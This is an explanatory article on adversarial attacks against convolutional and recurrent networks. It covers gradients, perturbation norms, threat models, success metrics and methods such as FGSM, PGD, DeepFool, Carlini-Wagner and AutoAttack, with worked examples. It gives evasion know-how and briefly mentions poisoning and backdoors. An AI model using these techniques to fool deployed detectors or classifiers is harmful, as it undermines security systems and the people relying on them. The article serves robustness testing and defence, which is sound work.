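# Adversarial attacks on convolutional and recurrent neural networks, from images to speech, text, medicine and security

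## What convolutional and recurrent networks compute, and what an adversarial attack is

An adversarial attack is a deliberate, usually small change to an input that makes a trained machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the standard example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used an altered photograph of a panda to attack GoogLeNet, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large image collection. They shifted the numbers that make up the picture up or down by 0.007, using a calculation on the network to choose the direction of each shift. People see the same panda in both versions, but GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to figures reproduced in *Adversarial Examples* (2018).

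An 8-bit image file records 256 levels of brightness, and *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that the panda perturbation is smaller than one level, so an ordinary image file cannot store it. The attack worked because the altered numbers were passed directly to the network. Anyone judging a report of a fooled network should therefore check whether the altered input was ever saved as a file or existed only as an array in memory.

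Researchers have since fooled networks that transcribe speech, analyse text, classify video and detect malicious software. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), records these attacks. Many of them work because the arithmetic engineers use to train a network also lets an attacker search for inputs on which it fails.

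### Scores, loss and two kinds of gradient

A network takes its input as a list of numbers. A grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels, for example, is a list of 784 brightness values. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. These are the "confidences" in the panda example. They are rescaled scores, so a confidence of 99.3% on an altered input does not mean the label is 99.3% likely to be right.

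The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output is. Classifiers commonly use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. The network gives "panda" a probability of 57.7% for the original image, so the loss is −ln(0.577), or about 0.55. For the altered copy, it gives "gibbon" 99.3%, which leaves at most 0.7% for "panda", so the loss is at least 4.96.

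A gradient is a list of slopes, each giving how fast the loss changes as one number changes. During training, the engineer holds the image fixed, computes the slope for every weight, and nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, repeating this over many images. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and computes the slope for every input value, which gives the input gradient. Changing each pixel in the direction that raises the loss moves the network's output away from the right answer.

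Both calculations use backpropagation, which starts at the loss and works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule to multiply the slopes. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the attacker's calculation as the usual training procedure with the inputs in place of the parameters. An attacker who has the weights therefore needs little beyond standard training software.

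For a small network the input gradient fits on one line. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, write it out for a network with one hidden layer and a single output g between 0 and 1:

∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖ δₖ(1 − δₖ) vₖᵢ

Here vₖᵢ is the weight from input i to hidden unit k, δₖ is that unit's output, and wₖ is the weight from the unit to the final output. Each term of the sum corresponds to one path from the input value to the output.

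When the output g is very close to 0 or 1, the factor g(1 − g) is close to zero, and the gradient gives an attacker almost nothing to follow. This can mislead testers into thinking a network is secure. Biggio and colleagues encountered the problem with detectors of malicious PDF files. Plain gradient descent stalled on most files when the detector was a neural network, which made the networks look much safer than the other classifiers in the test. The attack made progress again when they added a term that pulled the altered file towards known legitimate ones, which showed that the networks were still vulnerable.

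Goodfellow and colleagues explain why changes too small to see can have such a large effect, starting with a single weighted sum over n input values. If every value shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so with ε = 0.007 and an average weight size of 0.01, the sum grows by about 10.5, although no pixel has visibly changed. With few inputs, the changes have to be larger. In a toy network in *Adversarial Examples*, it takes shifts of 0.5 in the inputs to move the output from 0.2689 to 0.8176.

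The sum is exact only for linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that deep networks behave similarly. They argued, plausibly, that designers favour components such as ReLU and the LSTM (a recurrent design described below) because these behave almost linearly and are therefore easy to train.

### What a convolutional layer does

A convolutional network (CNN) consists mainly of convolution, pooling and fully connected layers, and is trained by backpropagation (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018, *Convolutional neural networks*). The convolution layer applies a small grid of weights, called a filter, to one patch of the image after another.

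A 3-by-3 filter fits in nine positions on a 5-by-5-pixel input when it moves one pixel at a time. At each position, the convolutional layer multiplies the filter's nine weights by the nine pixels underneath and adds the products. The nine sums form a 3-by-3 grid called the feature map. One filter in *Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has ones in its corners and centre and zeros elsewhere, so each sum is the total of five pixels. Trained filters have less regular weights and typically respond to edges, textures or, in deeper layers, larger patterns.

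The filter uses the same nine weights at every position. A fully connected layer between the same two grids would need 225 weights, one for each pair of input and output values. Because the weights are shared, a filter that responds to a vertical edge in one corner will respond to the same edge anywhere else.

The overlap between filter positions matters to an attacker because the input gradient at a pixel is the sum of the pixel's effects through every position that covers it. In the 5-by-5 input, the centre pixel lies under the filter in all nine positions, while a corner pixel lies under it in only one.

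Pooling then shrinks the feature map. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) describes a window that slides across the map and summarises each region, usually by its average or its maximum. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the first 2-by-2 window holds the values 1, 1, 5 and 6, and max pooling keeps the 6. A slight change to either of the 1s has no effect on later layers, and the gradient passes only through the 6. Pooling absorbs some small shifts and some noise, but it does not stop every adversarial perturbation, since GoogLeNet has pooling layers and still classified the perturbed panda image as a gibbon.

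### What a recurrent layer does

A recurrent network (RNN) handles sequences: words in a sentence, samples of sound, readings from a sensor. It processes one step at a time and carries a hidden state, a set of numbers that stands for what has come before. In its simplest form,

h(t) = φ(w·h(t−1) + u·x(t) + b)

where x(t) is the input at step t, h(t−1) is the state left by the previous step, w and u are weights, b is a bias, and φ is a nonlinear function, often the hyperbolic tangent. The weights stay the same at every step, much as a filter's weights stay the same at every position in an image. A final layer turns the states into an output, which can be one label for the whole sequence or a new value at each step.

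An early input affects later outputs only through this chain of states. If w = 0.5, u = 1 and b = 0, and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, the hidden states are 0.762, 0.363 and 0.180. If the first input is 1.1 instead, the third state becomes 0.188, so a change of 0.1 in the first input changes the state two steps later by only 0.008. With larger weights the effect can grow instead. Over a long sequence, either shrinking or growth makes training hard.

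The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a memory cell and gates. The gates are learned multipliers between 0 and 1 that control how much old content the cell keeps, how much new content enters it, and how much of its content reaches the output. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) works similarly but has two gates and no separate cell.

Backpropagation uses the chain rule, which needs a path with a beginning and an end. Engineers and attackers can both apply backpropagation to a recurrent network by unrolling the loop from h(t−1) to h(t), which means writing out the steps as one long network without loops.

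### The definition, and what it leaves open

A model f gives an input x the label f(x). In the basic definition, an adversarial example is x + z, where z is the smallest change that makes f(x + z) differ from f(x). Papernot and colleagues use this definition and measure the size of z with a norm suited to the data. L2 is ordinary distance, L∞ is the largest change to any single value, and L0 is the number of values changed. The panda perturbation has an L∞ size of 0.007. When a model outputs a sequence, "differs" is too vague to be useful, so Papernot and colleagues instead require the output to be within a set distance of a sequence the attacker has chosen.

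In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) posed the problem of finding the smallest L2 change to an image that produces a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel within its valid range. Finding the true minimum is hard, so they approximated it, as does nearly everyone else. A "minimum distortion" found this way is an upper limit on the true minimum, because a smaller change may exist.

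Verification gives a lower bound on the smallest change to an input that alters its label. A model is locally robust at x, within a radius δ, if every input inside that radius gets the same label as x. Xu and colleagues checked this for a handwritten 6, varying the features that enter the network's fully connected layers rather than the pixels. They found that no misclassification was possible at δ = 0.2, but at δ = 0.3 the network could classify the 6 as a 5.

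A small adversarial change can cause more errors than a larger random one. Szegedy and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits by an average of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a small fully connected network misclassified all of them. The same network made no errors with random noise at 0.1, and noise at 0.3 caused 5% errors. Robustness to noise is therefore weak evidence of robustness to an attack.

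The formula also compares the model's output on the changed input, f(x + z), with its output on the original, f(x), rather than with the correct label. It works only if the model was right about the original and the change doesn't alter the correct label. The second condition is doubtful in an example from Biggio and colleagues, who altered an image of a "3" until a classifier took it for a "7". The plain gradient attack produced an image that only weakly resembled a 7. With their extra term included, the image looked like a mixture of the two digits, so its correct label is debatable.

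Adversarial changes do not have to be invisible either. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* says it is a common misunderstanding that they must be, and defines an adversarial example as an input that someone designed to cause a mistake. Whether the change should be the smallest one that works is also disputed. A slight adjustment of the threshold can stop an input that barely crosses the decision boundary, so a sensible attacker would use the whole perturbation budget to make the wrong answer as confident as possible. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, conclude that minimal changes are good for studying how sensitive a model is, but that security tests should use high-confidence ones. The definition based on minimal changes is still the usual starting point, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026)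 opens with a similar one.

### From spam filters to neural networks

Spam filters were among the first targets, though NIST's taxonomy traces the idea back to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described spammers who added innocent words to their messages and broke up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. They then computed the lowest-cost set of changes that would get a message past a simple word-based filter, which is the definition above with cost in place of a norm. Such filters were linear, and for some years researchers hoped that nonlinear models would be harder to evade. Biggio and Roli quote a 2013 test that seemed to support this, in which the harshest evasion strategy its designers could think of succeeded with only 0.025% of malicious PDF files. But that strategy suited linear classifiers. In the same year,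 Biggio and colleagues followed the gradient of the nonlinear model instead, and evaded both neural networks and support vector machines, then a leading type of classifier. Szegedy and colleagues reached a similar method in 2013 while studying what image networks had learned. They expected that changing a label would take visible changes to the object or its background, but found that almost invisible changes were enough. AlexNet, a well-known convolutional network, labelled a whole series of altered pictures "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues gave such inputs the name still used today, "adversarial examples".

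All of these attacks alter only the input to a trained model, and NIST calls them evasion attacks. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training, for instance by inserting or altering training samples. In a backdoor attack, the attacker does both, planting a pattern during training and later adding it to an input to trigger the error. Poisoning requires different access and different defences from evasion, and a model that passes a test for adversarial examples may still contain a backdoor.

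### Where these networks still run

Transformers, which use attention to relate all parts of an input to one another, now dominate language processing and much of computer vision. Convolutional networks remain prominent in medical imaging. *Developments in Deep Learning Artificial Neural Network Techniques for Medical Image Analysis*, a review from April 2025, covers their use on MRI, CT, X-ray, ultrasound and tissue images, though a review of research is better evidence of what researchers are trying than of what hospitals use. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that most industrial applications of AI were still predictive systems, which classify or forecast rather than generate text and pictures. They include convolutional networks among their examples of predictive models.

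Recurrent networks suit jobs where data arrives one step at a time and memory is scarce, such as recognising speech on a phone or monitoring the readings of a medical or industrial sensor. In 2026, a tester is most likely to find them in those jobs or in older systems. A company with a working fraud filter, for example, has little reason to replace it with a newer architecture.

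## What to settle before testing a network

Before running an attack, a tester has to decide what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows, which changes to the input are allowed, and how to count successes. The first three make up the threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a claim that a network is robust is either impossible to test or trivially false. If the attacker may do anything, swapping a photograph of a cat for one of a dog counts as an attack, and every classifier fails. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that success rates cannot be compared directly across different threat models or goals.

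### The attacker's goal

NIST's March 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, sorts attacks by the damage they do. Availability attacks keep other users from getting timely service, privacy attacks extract information about the model or its training data, and integrity attacks make the model give outputs that suit the attacker. The taxonomy places evasion, and therefore adversarial examples, under integrity. A network that passes a test for adversarial examples may still leak its training data.

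The next choice is between an untargeted and a targeted attack. Let y be the correct label and t a wrong label that the attacker has picked. In the notation used earlier, the definitions in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) are:

untargeted: f(x + z) ≠ y

targeted: f(x + z) = t

Every successful targeted attack also counts as an untargeted success, so the success rate for targeted attacks should be lower on the same network. The gap can be wide. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack succeeds if it makes the network mistake one breed of dog for another.

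Calling an attack "targeted" doesn't specify how the tester picks the target label t. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reported results for a random wrong label, the easiest one and the hardest one. A handwritten 4 probably needs less change to pass for a 9 than for a 0, so the three results can differ a good deal on the same image.

Sometimes only one kind of error matters. Someone who writes malicious software wants a detector to classify it as harmless, and usually gains nothing if the detector flags a harmless program. A test of that threat should start from malicious files only.

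### The attacker's knowledge

In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture, settings and any defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works, but may be able to send inputs and see outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

Other researchers use these terms more loosely. An attacker who has the weights but has never seen the training data is gray-box in NIST's scheme, while Carlini and colleagues define white-box as complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. "Black-box" covers an even wider range of attackers, who may see a probability for every class or only the winning label, and may have ten queries or a million. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds "no-box"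 for an attacker with no direct access. A useful report lists what the attacker had instead of giving only one of these terms.

White-box testing is meant to measure the worst case. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a network that withstands every white-box attack within the budget also withstands every black-box attack within it, but a network that withstands black-box attacks may still fail against white-box ones. Random testing is a poor substitute because it can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker who can follow the gradient may find one quickly.

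Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography, is to assume that the enemy knows how the system works and to rely only on secrets that are easy to replace, such as keys. A network's weights are a poor secret by that standard, because replacing them means retraining the network. An attacker can also often manage without the weights by crafting adversarial inputs against a similar network and using them on the target.

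A black-box test is closer to an outsider's real position. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about what third parties could access. Outsiders had the access needed for white-box evasion in 4.1% of cases and for black-box evasion in 34.6%. About 16% of respondents allowed fewer than 100 queries and about 16% allowed any number, but only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that eight of the eleven published black-box attacks in the comparison needed. Network intrusion detectors are even less accessible. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that a real attacker cannot see their gradients and that they were not designed for outsiders to query.

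These figures describe official access, and attackers may have more. Almost half of the respondents in Grosse and colleagues' survey said they fine-tuned models from third parties. If the original model is public, an outsider can download it and run a white-box attack on a model closely related to the target. An owner who holds the weights therefore has little reason to skip the white-box test. A black-box test under the query limit the service enforces then gives a better idea of how hard an attack would be for an outsider.

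### Which changes to allow, and how to measure them

Of the six attacker capabilities that Vassilev and colleagues list, white-box evasion needs only one, control of the inputs. For images, researchers usually limit that control with a norm. If the perturbation z has the values z₁ to zₙ, the formulas for the three norms introduced earlier are:

L0: ‖z‖₀ = the number of values zᵢ that are not zero

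L2: ‖z‖₂ = √(z₁² + z₂² + … + zₙ²)

L∞: ‖z‖∞ = the largest |zᵢ|

Take four pixels with brightness 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, and suppose an attack changes them to 0.23, 0.50, 0.66 and 0.90. The perturbation is (0.03, 0, −0.04, 0). Two values changed, so the L0 size is 2. The L2 size is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05, and the L∞ size is 0.04. (L0 is not strictly a norm, since doubling the perturbation leaves it at 2, but everyone calls it one.)

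The choice of norm can change which of two perturbations is larger. On a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels, brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives an L∞ size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 2.8. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives a size of 1 under both norms, so it is the larger change by L∞ but the smaller by L2. A budget of "ε = 1" is therefore meaningless unless the report names the norm.

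The perturbation budget also needs a stated scale. A common L∞ budget for images, eight of the 256 brightness levels, may be written as 8/255, 8 or 0.031. Conventions for counting L0 changes also differ. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once if any of its three colour values changes, so their figure can be as low as a third of the number of changed values.

The appropriate budget depends on the images. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read MNIST's handwritten digits under noise of 0.3, but that noise of 0.2 makes most of CIFAR-10's small colour photographs unrecognisable.

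A norm suits pixels because pixel values are quantities. A brightness of 0.51 looks like 0.50, so a small enough change leaves the correct label the same, and the tester can reuse that label for thousands of altered images without anyone checking them. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe this as spreading labels from known points to their neighbours. It works only for images close to the original. They also point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person but is usually a large change in any norm. In the extreme case of vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, the shift swaps the colour of every pixel.

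The size of a change to a text is hard to measure, partly because words are not quantities. A program may store "good" as number 4,017 in its vocabulary and "goose" as 4,018, but the difference of 1 means nothing. Counting changed words can also mislead, because replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes only one word but reverses the correct label. A position-by-position comparison registers a change almost everywhere if a word is inserted at the start of a sentence, because all the other words move along by one place.

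Changing one byte of a program file can stop the program from running, while a large block of data that the program never reads may not affect how it behaves. The relevant limit on an attack is therefore whether the file still does its job, which a norm doesn't measure.

### Counting successes

Suppose a tester has 1,000 inputs. The network gets 900 right, and an untargeted attack flips 720 of those to a wrong label. The attack success rate is 720/900, or 80%. The network still gets 180 of the 1,000 right, so its robust accuracy is 18%. Its total error under attack is 82%, made up of the 720 flipped inputs and the 100 it got wrong before the attack.

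All three figures are correct, and they describe one experiment. If one paper reports "80% success" and another "82% error", a hasty reader will conclude that the second network did worse. A comparison with a weaker network shows how far the measures can diverge:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack, of 1,000 | 900 | 600 |
| Flipped by the attack | 720 | 420 |
| Attack success rate | 80% | 70% |
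| Robust accuracy | 18% | 18% |
| Total error under attack | 82% | 82% |

Network B is more robust by success rate, but the two networks have the same robust accuracy, and B was far less accurate before the attack. The leaderboard RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under a standard attack called AutoAttack (*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, 2024), so a success rate from elsewhere cannot be compared directly with its scores.

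Carlini and colleagues tell testers to report the accuracy before the attack as well, because a defence that lowers it a good deal may not be useful. With that figure, a reader can also convert one measure into the other:

robust accuracy = accuracy before attack × (1 − success rate)

For network A, robust accuracy is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, or 18%. The formula fails for targeted attacks. If 360 of the 720 flipped inputs received the label the attacker wanted and the rest received other wrong labels, the targeted success rate is 40%, but robust accuracy is still 18%. The formula also fails when a paper counts any change of label as a success, even where the original label was wrong, as some do according to Carlini and colleagues. If the attack on network A also changed the label of 90 of the 100 inputs it had misclassified, such a paper would report 810 successes out of 1,000, or 81%.

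Some attacks have no fixed budget and search for the smallest change that works. They should always succeed if the change can be large enough, so the figure to report is the mean or median size of the change. This figure, too, depends on whether it includes inputs the network already gets wrong, which need no change. If 900 of 1,000 inputs are classified correctly and need an average L2 change of 2.0, the average over all 1,000 is 1.8.

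### The dispute over small-norm attacks

Gilmer and colleagues argue that most of this testing does not match any real attacker. They reviewed well over fifty papers on defences and found that nearly all made the same assumption, that the attacker receives a random input and may change it only within a small norm. They then considered the constraints real attackers face. Someone pirating a pay-per-view boxing match must keep the fight watchable, but can crop the picture or add a border. A spammer must deliver an advertisement, but can design the image from scratch. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can show the camera anything. They also searched for a real system in which the attacker would need to make the altered input indistinguishable from the original to people, and found no compelling case.

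Researchers often motivate small perturbations with the well-known example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car. Such an attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

They add that an attacker may not need to alter an input at all. Network A above gets 10% of ordinary inputs wrong, so someone who submits 20 at random has about an 88% chance of at least one error. Many defences raise the error rate on ordinary inputs and so make this approach easier. The argument applies less to an attacker who needs one particular file or photograph to get through.

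Gilmer and colleagues also tested a digit classifier that Madry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples with an L∞ limit of 0.3. Nobody had yet broken the classifier within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit and changed only the background, leaving the digits readable, and the classifier's robust accuracy fell to zero. Even drawing a line across the image at a random angle produced an error after a median of six tries, with no access to the weights.

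Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of it in the paper itself. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that the right trade-off depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison of image classifiers, a network trained to resist attack was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers using the assumed method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

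Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues gave a fuller reply in 2019. They concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them because they are precise enough for different researchers to measure the same thing, and because a network that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker with more freedom. The "worst case" in a small-norm test is only the worst case inside the budget. Under their rules, the background experiment therefore does not refute Madry and colleagues, who claimed robustness only within that budget, though it does show how little the claim covers.

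Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, similarly view withstanding norm-limited attacks as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. They add that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. They ask researchers to state whether a paper is about a real security risk or about understanding how models fail, and readers to judge it accordingly.

The reply is strongest for images that an attacker can upload as files, because that attacker can make every small change the test allows. It is weaker for data that must satisfy constraints of its own. NIST's taxonomy cites two studies of security data in which attacks designed for images produced inputs that could not exist. If a network fails only on such inputs, a realistic attacker may be unable to exploit the failure.

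## Attacking a convolutional network through its gradients

An attacker who has a network's weights can compute the input gradient, and most of the methods below differ mainly in how they use this gradient. Readers of a test report need to know which method produced the results, because a weak attack can make a vulnerable network look safe.

### From a slow search to a single step

Szegedy and colleagues approximated the smallest change z that gives an image x a chosen wrong label t by solving an easier problem:

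minimise c·‖z‖ + L(x + z, t), with every value of x + z between 0 and 1

Here L(x + z, t) is the loss the network would have if t were the correct label, and the constant c sets the weight given to the size of the change. They solved this with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses recent gradients to estimate the curvature of the loss, and repeated the search with different values of c to find a small change that still made the network output t. They found an adversarial example for every image they tried. On AlexNet, the average change across 64 randomly chosen photographs was 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two of the 256 brightness levels.

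That figure is an L2 size divided by the square root of the number of values, so readers need to convert it before comparing it with later work. For example, the 0.058 per pixel that fooled their small digit network is an L2 size of 0.058 × 28, or about 1.6.

Goodfellow and colleagues dropped the search and took one step, which they called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

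Here ∇ₓL is the input gradient, y is the correct label, and "sign" turns each slope into +1, −1 or 0. Every pixel value whose slope is not zero moves by ε. If the loss were linear in the pixels, this change would raise it as much as possible within an L∞ budget of ε. For an L2 budget, the attacker moves along the gradient itself, scaled to length ε.

The method needs one backward pass per image. On MNIST's digits, with ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. On CIFAR-10's colour photographs, with ε = 0.1, it raised a convolutional network's error rate to 87.15%. These perturbations are large by present standards, since 0.1 is about 25 brightness levels and testers now usually allow eight.

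A network small enough to work through by hand shows what the step does. It has four inputs, (0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.9), and one filter, (1, −1). At each of three positions, the filter subtracts the right input from the left one, which gives −0.3, 0.1 and −0.5. ReLU replaces the negative numbers with zero, leaving 0, 0.1 and 0. Subtracting 0.05 from their sum gives a score of 0.05. A positive score means class A, the correct class for this input.

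Only the middle position contributes to the score, so the slopes for the four inputs are 0, 1, −1 and 0. To lower the score with ε = 0.04, the attacker subtracts 0.04 from the second input and adds 0.04 to the third. The input becomes (0.2, 0.46, 0.44, 0.9), the middle difference shrinks from 0.1 to 0.02, and the score falls to −0.03, which flips the class. Any ε above 0.025 would have been enough.

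Only two inputs moved the score in that example. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and if a linear score gives them weights of average size 0.01, a budget of 8/255 moves the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If all the weights have size 0.01 and each value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the score typically moves by about 0.017, about 55 times less.

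### Fewer pixels or a shorter distance

FGSM changes nearly every pixel a little. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, did the opposite and changed a few pixels a lot. For each pixel i they computed a saliency value:

S(i) = (∂pₜ/∂xᵢ) · |Σⱼ ∂pⱼ/∂xᵢ|

The network's output for the target class is pₜ, and the sum runs over all the other classes. S(i) is zero unless raising the pixel raises the target's output and lowers the others' combined output. The attack picks the pair of pixels with the best joint value, raises both to the limit, recomputes the slopes and repeats. On a convolutional network for MNIST, it reached the chosen label 97% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. Searching pairs scales badly, because a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 11 billion pairs of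 values.

The one-pixel attack changes only a single pixel of the image. The attacker looks for the position p and colour v that most increase the loss, or the target's probability. Jiawei Su and colleagues, who introduced the attack in 2017, searched with differential evolution, which uses no gradients. They started with a pool of random candidates, each a position and a colour, made new ones by adding the scaled difference of two candidates to a third, and kept whichever did better. In the published version of their paper, changing one pixel was enough to reach at least one wrong class on 67.97% of CIFAR-10 images but only 16.04% of ImageNet images.

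*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies and describes the attack as reliable. The ImageNet figure doesn't support that for large photographs. The review does note that the vulnerability is greater in low-resolution images, where each pixel carries more of the content, and it criticises the field for relying on toy benchmarks.

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2015, looks for the shortest L2 distance to a wrong label. If the score is linear, s(x) = w·x + b, the nearest point on the decision boundary has an exact formula:

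z = −s(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

In the small network above, s(x) is 0.05 and w is (0, 1, −1, 0), so the second input falls by 0.025, the third rises by 0.025, and the perturbation's L2 size is 0.035. A real network is not linear, so DeepFool approximates it as linear near the current image, moves the image to the estimated boundary, and repeats both steps until the label changes. With many classes, it moves the image toward the boundary it estimates is closest. On LeNet, an early convolutional network for digits, DeepFool's average perturbation had a fifth of the image's L2 size, while FGSM needed one as large as the image. However, DeepFool is untargeted and stops just past the boundary.

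Carlini and Wagner went back to the trade-off between size and success but changed the term that measures success:

minimise ‖z‖₂² + c · max(maxᵢ sᵢ(x + z) − sₜ(x + z), −κ)

The sᵢ are the network's raw scores, before softmax, for every class except the target t. The second term falls until the target's score exceeds every other score by κ, so a tester who wants a confident error can raise κ. To keep pixels between 0 and 1 without clipping them, Carlini and Wagner wrote each pixel as ½(tanh(u) + 1) and optimised u.

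Carlini and Wagner aimed this attack at defensive distillation, a training method that had reduced the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Distilled networks produce such large scores that their softmax outputs round to 0 or 1 and the gradient of the usual loss disappears, which is an example of gradient masking. Carlini and Wagner's attack works with the scores directly, and it succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. On MNIST, its average L2 change was 1.36 for the easiest wrong label, 1.76 for a random one and 2.60 for the hardest.

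### Many small steps

A single sign step relies on slopes measured at the original image, which may be wrong a short distance away. The basic iterative method takes smaller steps and measures the slopes again after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

"Clip" moves any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to the limit. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* uses a step size α of 0.15ε for most of its experiments. Twenty such steps add up to 3ε, so the search can reach the limit and still change direction. A momentum variant adds a fraction of the previous direction to each new gradient, which keeps the search from zigzagging.

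Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the iterative attack the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They called the attack projected gradient descent (PGD) and began each run at a random point inside the budget. The small network shows why the starting point matters. For the input (0.2, 0.44, 0.46, 0.9), all three filter outputs are negative, so ReLU sets them to zero, the score is −0.05, and every slope is zero. An attack that starts there has no direction to follow, even though raising the second input by 0.04 and lowering the third by 0.04 makes the score 0.01 and flips the class. With ε = 0.04, about 28% of random starts land where the slopes are not zero, so ten starts have a 96% chance of including at least one such point.

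The number of steps in an attack can decide the result of a robustness test. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, attacked an undefended convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. FGSM, which takes one step, left 47.88% of the correctly classified images correct, while PGD with 20 steps left 0.13%.

### One perturbation for many images

All of these attacks compute a separate change for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues looked for a single v that works on most images:

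‖v‖ ≤ ξ, and f(x + v) ≠ f(x) for at least a share 1 − δ of images

They went through a set of training images one at a time. Whenever v failed to change an image's label, they ran DeepFool on the image with v added, added the resulting perturbation to v, and shrank v back to the limit ξ. With an L∞ limit of 10 brightness levels on ImageNet, the final v changed the labels of 78.9% of new images on GoogLeNet and 93.3% on CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet. Those percentages count any change of label, even where the original label was wrong.

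An attacker can compute a universal perturbation in advance and add the same one to new images. The result is also evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets specific to each image.

### AutoAttack

PGD has settings, and a tester who chooses the step size badly will overestimate robustness. Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack to remove those choices. As Valentim and colleagues describe it, the package runs four attacks:

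- APGD, a version of PGD with momentum that shortens its own steps as the search proceeds, on the cross-entropy loss
- APGD again, aimed at particular wrong labels, on a different loss called DLR
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that reaches a wrong label
- Square, which changes random square patches and uses no gradients

An image counts as robust only if all four fail. The untargeted form of the DLR loss is

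−(s_y − maxᵢ sᵢ) / (s₍₁₎ − s₍₃₎)

where s_y is the correct class's score, the maximum runs over the other classes, and s₍₁₎ and s₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the loss is −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 would push softmax to its limit and flatten the cross-entropy gradient, but the DLR loss would still be −0.5.

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues show a short run on 50 CIFAR-10 images, 46 of which the network classifies correctly before any attack. APGD on cross-entropy causes it to misclassify 19 of those, and APGD on DLR causes it to misclassify one of the remaining 27, so robust accuracy is 26 out of 50, or 52%. Plain PGD had left it at 58%. On the full test set, the same network scores 59.53%. The 50-image estimate is imprecise because each image counts for two percentage points.

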